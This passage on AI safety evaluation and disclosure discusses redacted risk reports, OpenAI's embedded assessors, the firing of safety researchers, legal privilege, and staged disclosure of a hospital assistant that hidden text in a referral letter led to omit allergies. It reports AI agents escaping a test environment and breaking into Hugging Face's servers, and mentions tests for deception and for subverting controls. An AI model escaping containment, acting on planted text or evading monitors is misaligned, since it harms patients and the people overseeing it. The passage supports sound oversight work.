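The redactions led to a dispute with a committee of the British House of Commons. On 27 November its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic to explain them. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. White refused to give the committee the full report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

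METR reduces the problem by telling readers about the redactions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that the evaluators could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether their findings depended on redacted material. For its earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and considered whether it agreed with the company's public reasons for each kind of redaction. Readers still can't check the redacted evidence, but they know that someone outside the company has seen it.

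Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this isn't enough. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an outsider can't check a company's claims against a standard. Cotra argues that researchers won't be able to develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgements. This objection is strong where the methods are new, but it matters less for failures like the hospital's allergy one, since any competent tester could count the omissions and get roughly the same answer.

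Sharing confidential information with an evaluator also gives attackers another place to steal it from. In August METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March, and had probed its systems in May through a connection it had exposed by accident. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. It has six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name (METR, 2026). A company that sends its findings to a smaller evaluator should ask for at least a written account of who can open the files.

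### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published principles for this work later that month, which include time to fix findings before publication. Allowing time for fixes is a form of coordinated disclosure. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

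The terms differ between assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. The nonprofit has six weeks, starting in early December, to review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI also has to approve the staff. Transluce can ask for more access during the review and will report publicly what access OpenAI refused.

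Transluce controls what its report says, with two exceptions. OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information, and it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. At least one of the models it will examine is internal, so the public could miss results about a more advanced model than any it can use. The full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will see the evidence even if OpenAI's staff would prefer they didn't.

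Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something only from talking to an OpenAI employee, it can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

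That rule protects Apollo from repeating a mistake someone made in casual conversation. It could also keep an accurate remark out of the report if OpenAI declines to confirm it. Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Selected models, tests and records for six weeks | Selected models, data and staff for four months |
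| What the company can keep out of the report | Some sensitive information, but it has no veto | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, and staff remarks that nobody has confirmed |
| What the evaluator can tell readers anyway | Whether its findings depended on redacted information | What access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions and refusals to confirm limit the conclusions |

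METR will also work at OpenAI, looking for misbehaviour during the company's largest training run of one type and testing the systems that monitor models. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but considers it a retreat from Altman's promise.

Many safety researchers told NPR that the program falls far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026), and Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a definite conclusion. The pilots have barely begun, so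 their reports will be better evidence than the announcements. But Apollo's public complaint suggests that its right to describe the limits it works under has some value.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors depend on employees being willing to talk to them. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the alleged reason was sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

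OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

The researchers had published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups the day before, denying that they had mishandled information. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate a July incident. In that incident, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on ways to keep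 AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policy. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a researcher could share something in good faith, as part of the job, and still break a rule. The researchers also fear that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. That could happen whichever account is correct, because employees who don't know which message broke the policy may stop sending any.

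OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* forbids retaliation, provides an anonymous telephone line and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. That doesn't settle what employees may tell METR, which is a nonprofit, not a government agency. SB 53 protects some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, but mainly when they report to the authorities or to people within the company who can act.

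A company that invites an evaluator in should give its staff a written list of what they may share, and name someone who will answer questions about doubtful cases the same day. It should also say what happens after an honest mistake. If a tester at the bank attaches the wrong log to an email, the bank wants the tester to report it within the hour, but the tester probably won't if the last person to make that mistake lost their job.

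### Legal privilege

Lawyers sometimes advise a company to keep a red team's report under legal privilege, because someone harmed by a failure that the report had earlier rated "critical" could use it as evidence in a lawsuit against the company.

A company's claim that a security report is legally privileged can fail. After a data breach in 2019, the American bank Capital One had its lawyers commission a report from Mandiant, but in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work and would probably have needed the report anyway. It had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. After a breach in 2013, the retailer Target had one team carry out an ordinary investigation and a separate team help its lawyers, and it largely succeeded in protecting the second team's work.

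The rules vary between countries, but in the United States privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, so the hospital couldn't use it to hide that the assistant had omitted an allergy. Sending a privileged report to a supplier or an outside evaluator can also end the protection, so a company may have to choose between keeping the report out of court and getting help to fix the problem.

Lawyers who try hard to preserve privilege can make the technical work worse. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements in writing, and restricted who could read the results. The study covers breaches rather than red teams, but an engineer who receives a failure rate without the letter that caused the failures will also lack information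 needed to fix them.

The hospital should follow Target's example and keep two sets of documents. The tester's record would cover the facts, the tests and the repair, and go to everyone who needs it. Legal advice on the hospital's possible liability would go in a separate memo to senior management. An opponent in a future lawsuit could obtain the tester's record, but the hospital could also use it as evidence that it found the problem, told the supplier and fixed it. That would put the hospital in a much better position than if it had known about the problem and done nothing.

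### Deciding what to publish

Fear of misuse, of lawsuits and of competitors can each justify withholding different information. Fear of misuse is a good reason to keep the hospital's letter private but a poor reason to hide the failure rate, because a criminal gains little from knowing that the figure is 6, and another hospital could use it to decide whether doctors should rely on the summaries. Fear of lawsuits justifies careful wording and a separate memo from the lawyer, but not a failure to warn doctors.

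Commercial secrecy is the hardest of the three to assess from outside. A developer can reasonably hide how it trained a model, since a competitor could quickly copy the method. Secrecy is harder to justify when the hidden information is also the main evidence that the model is safe, because the people who bear the risk then have to take the company's word for it. Showing the evidence to an independent evaluator, or to a committee with the power to act, is a sensible compromise. The evaluator should be free to say how much is missing, and the company should give a reason for each redaction.

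Withholding the details of an attack is most useful while few people know them. If the hospital learns that the same text is already circulating on a public forum, secrecy mainly keeps other hospitals from protecting themselves. They need a warning that day, with enough detail to search their own letters.

Otherwise, the hospital could share the allergy failure in stages. It would send the supplier the full record of the failure on the first day. Within the week, it would tell other hospitals that the assistant can omit allergies and that doctors should check the patient's full record. It would publish a short account once the supplier's repair had passed the retest, or after 90 days if the supplier had not produced a repair. The account would describe the attack as hidden text in a referral letter and give the failure rates with the hidden text, without it, and in the retest. The letter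 would go only to people who could show that they needed it to test their own systems.
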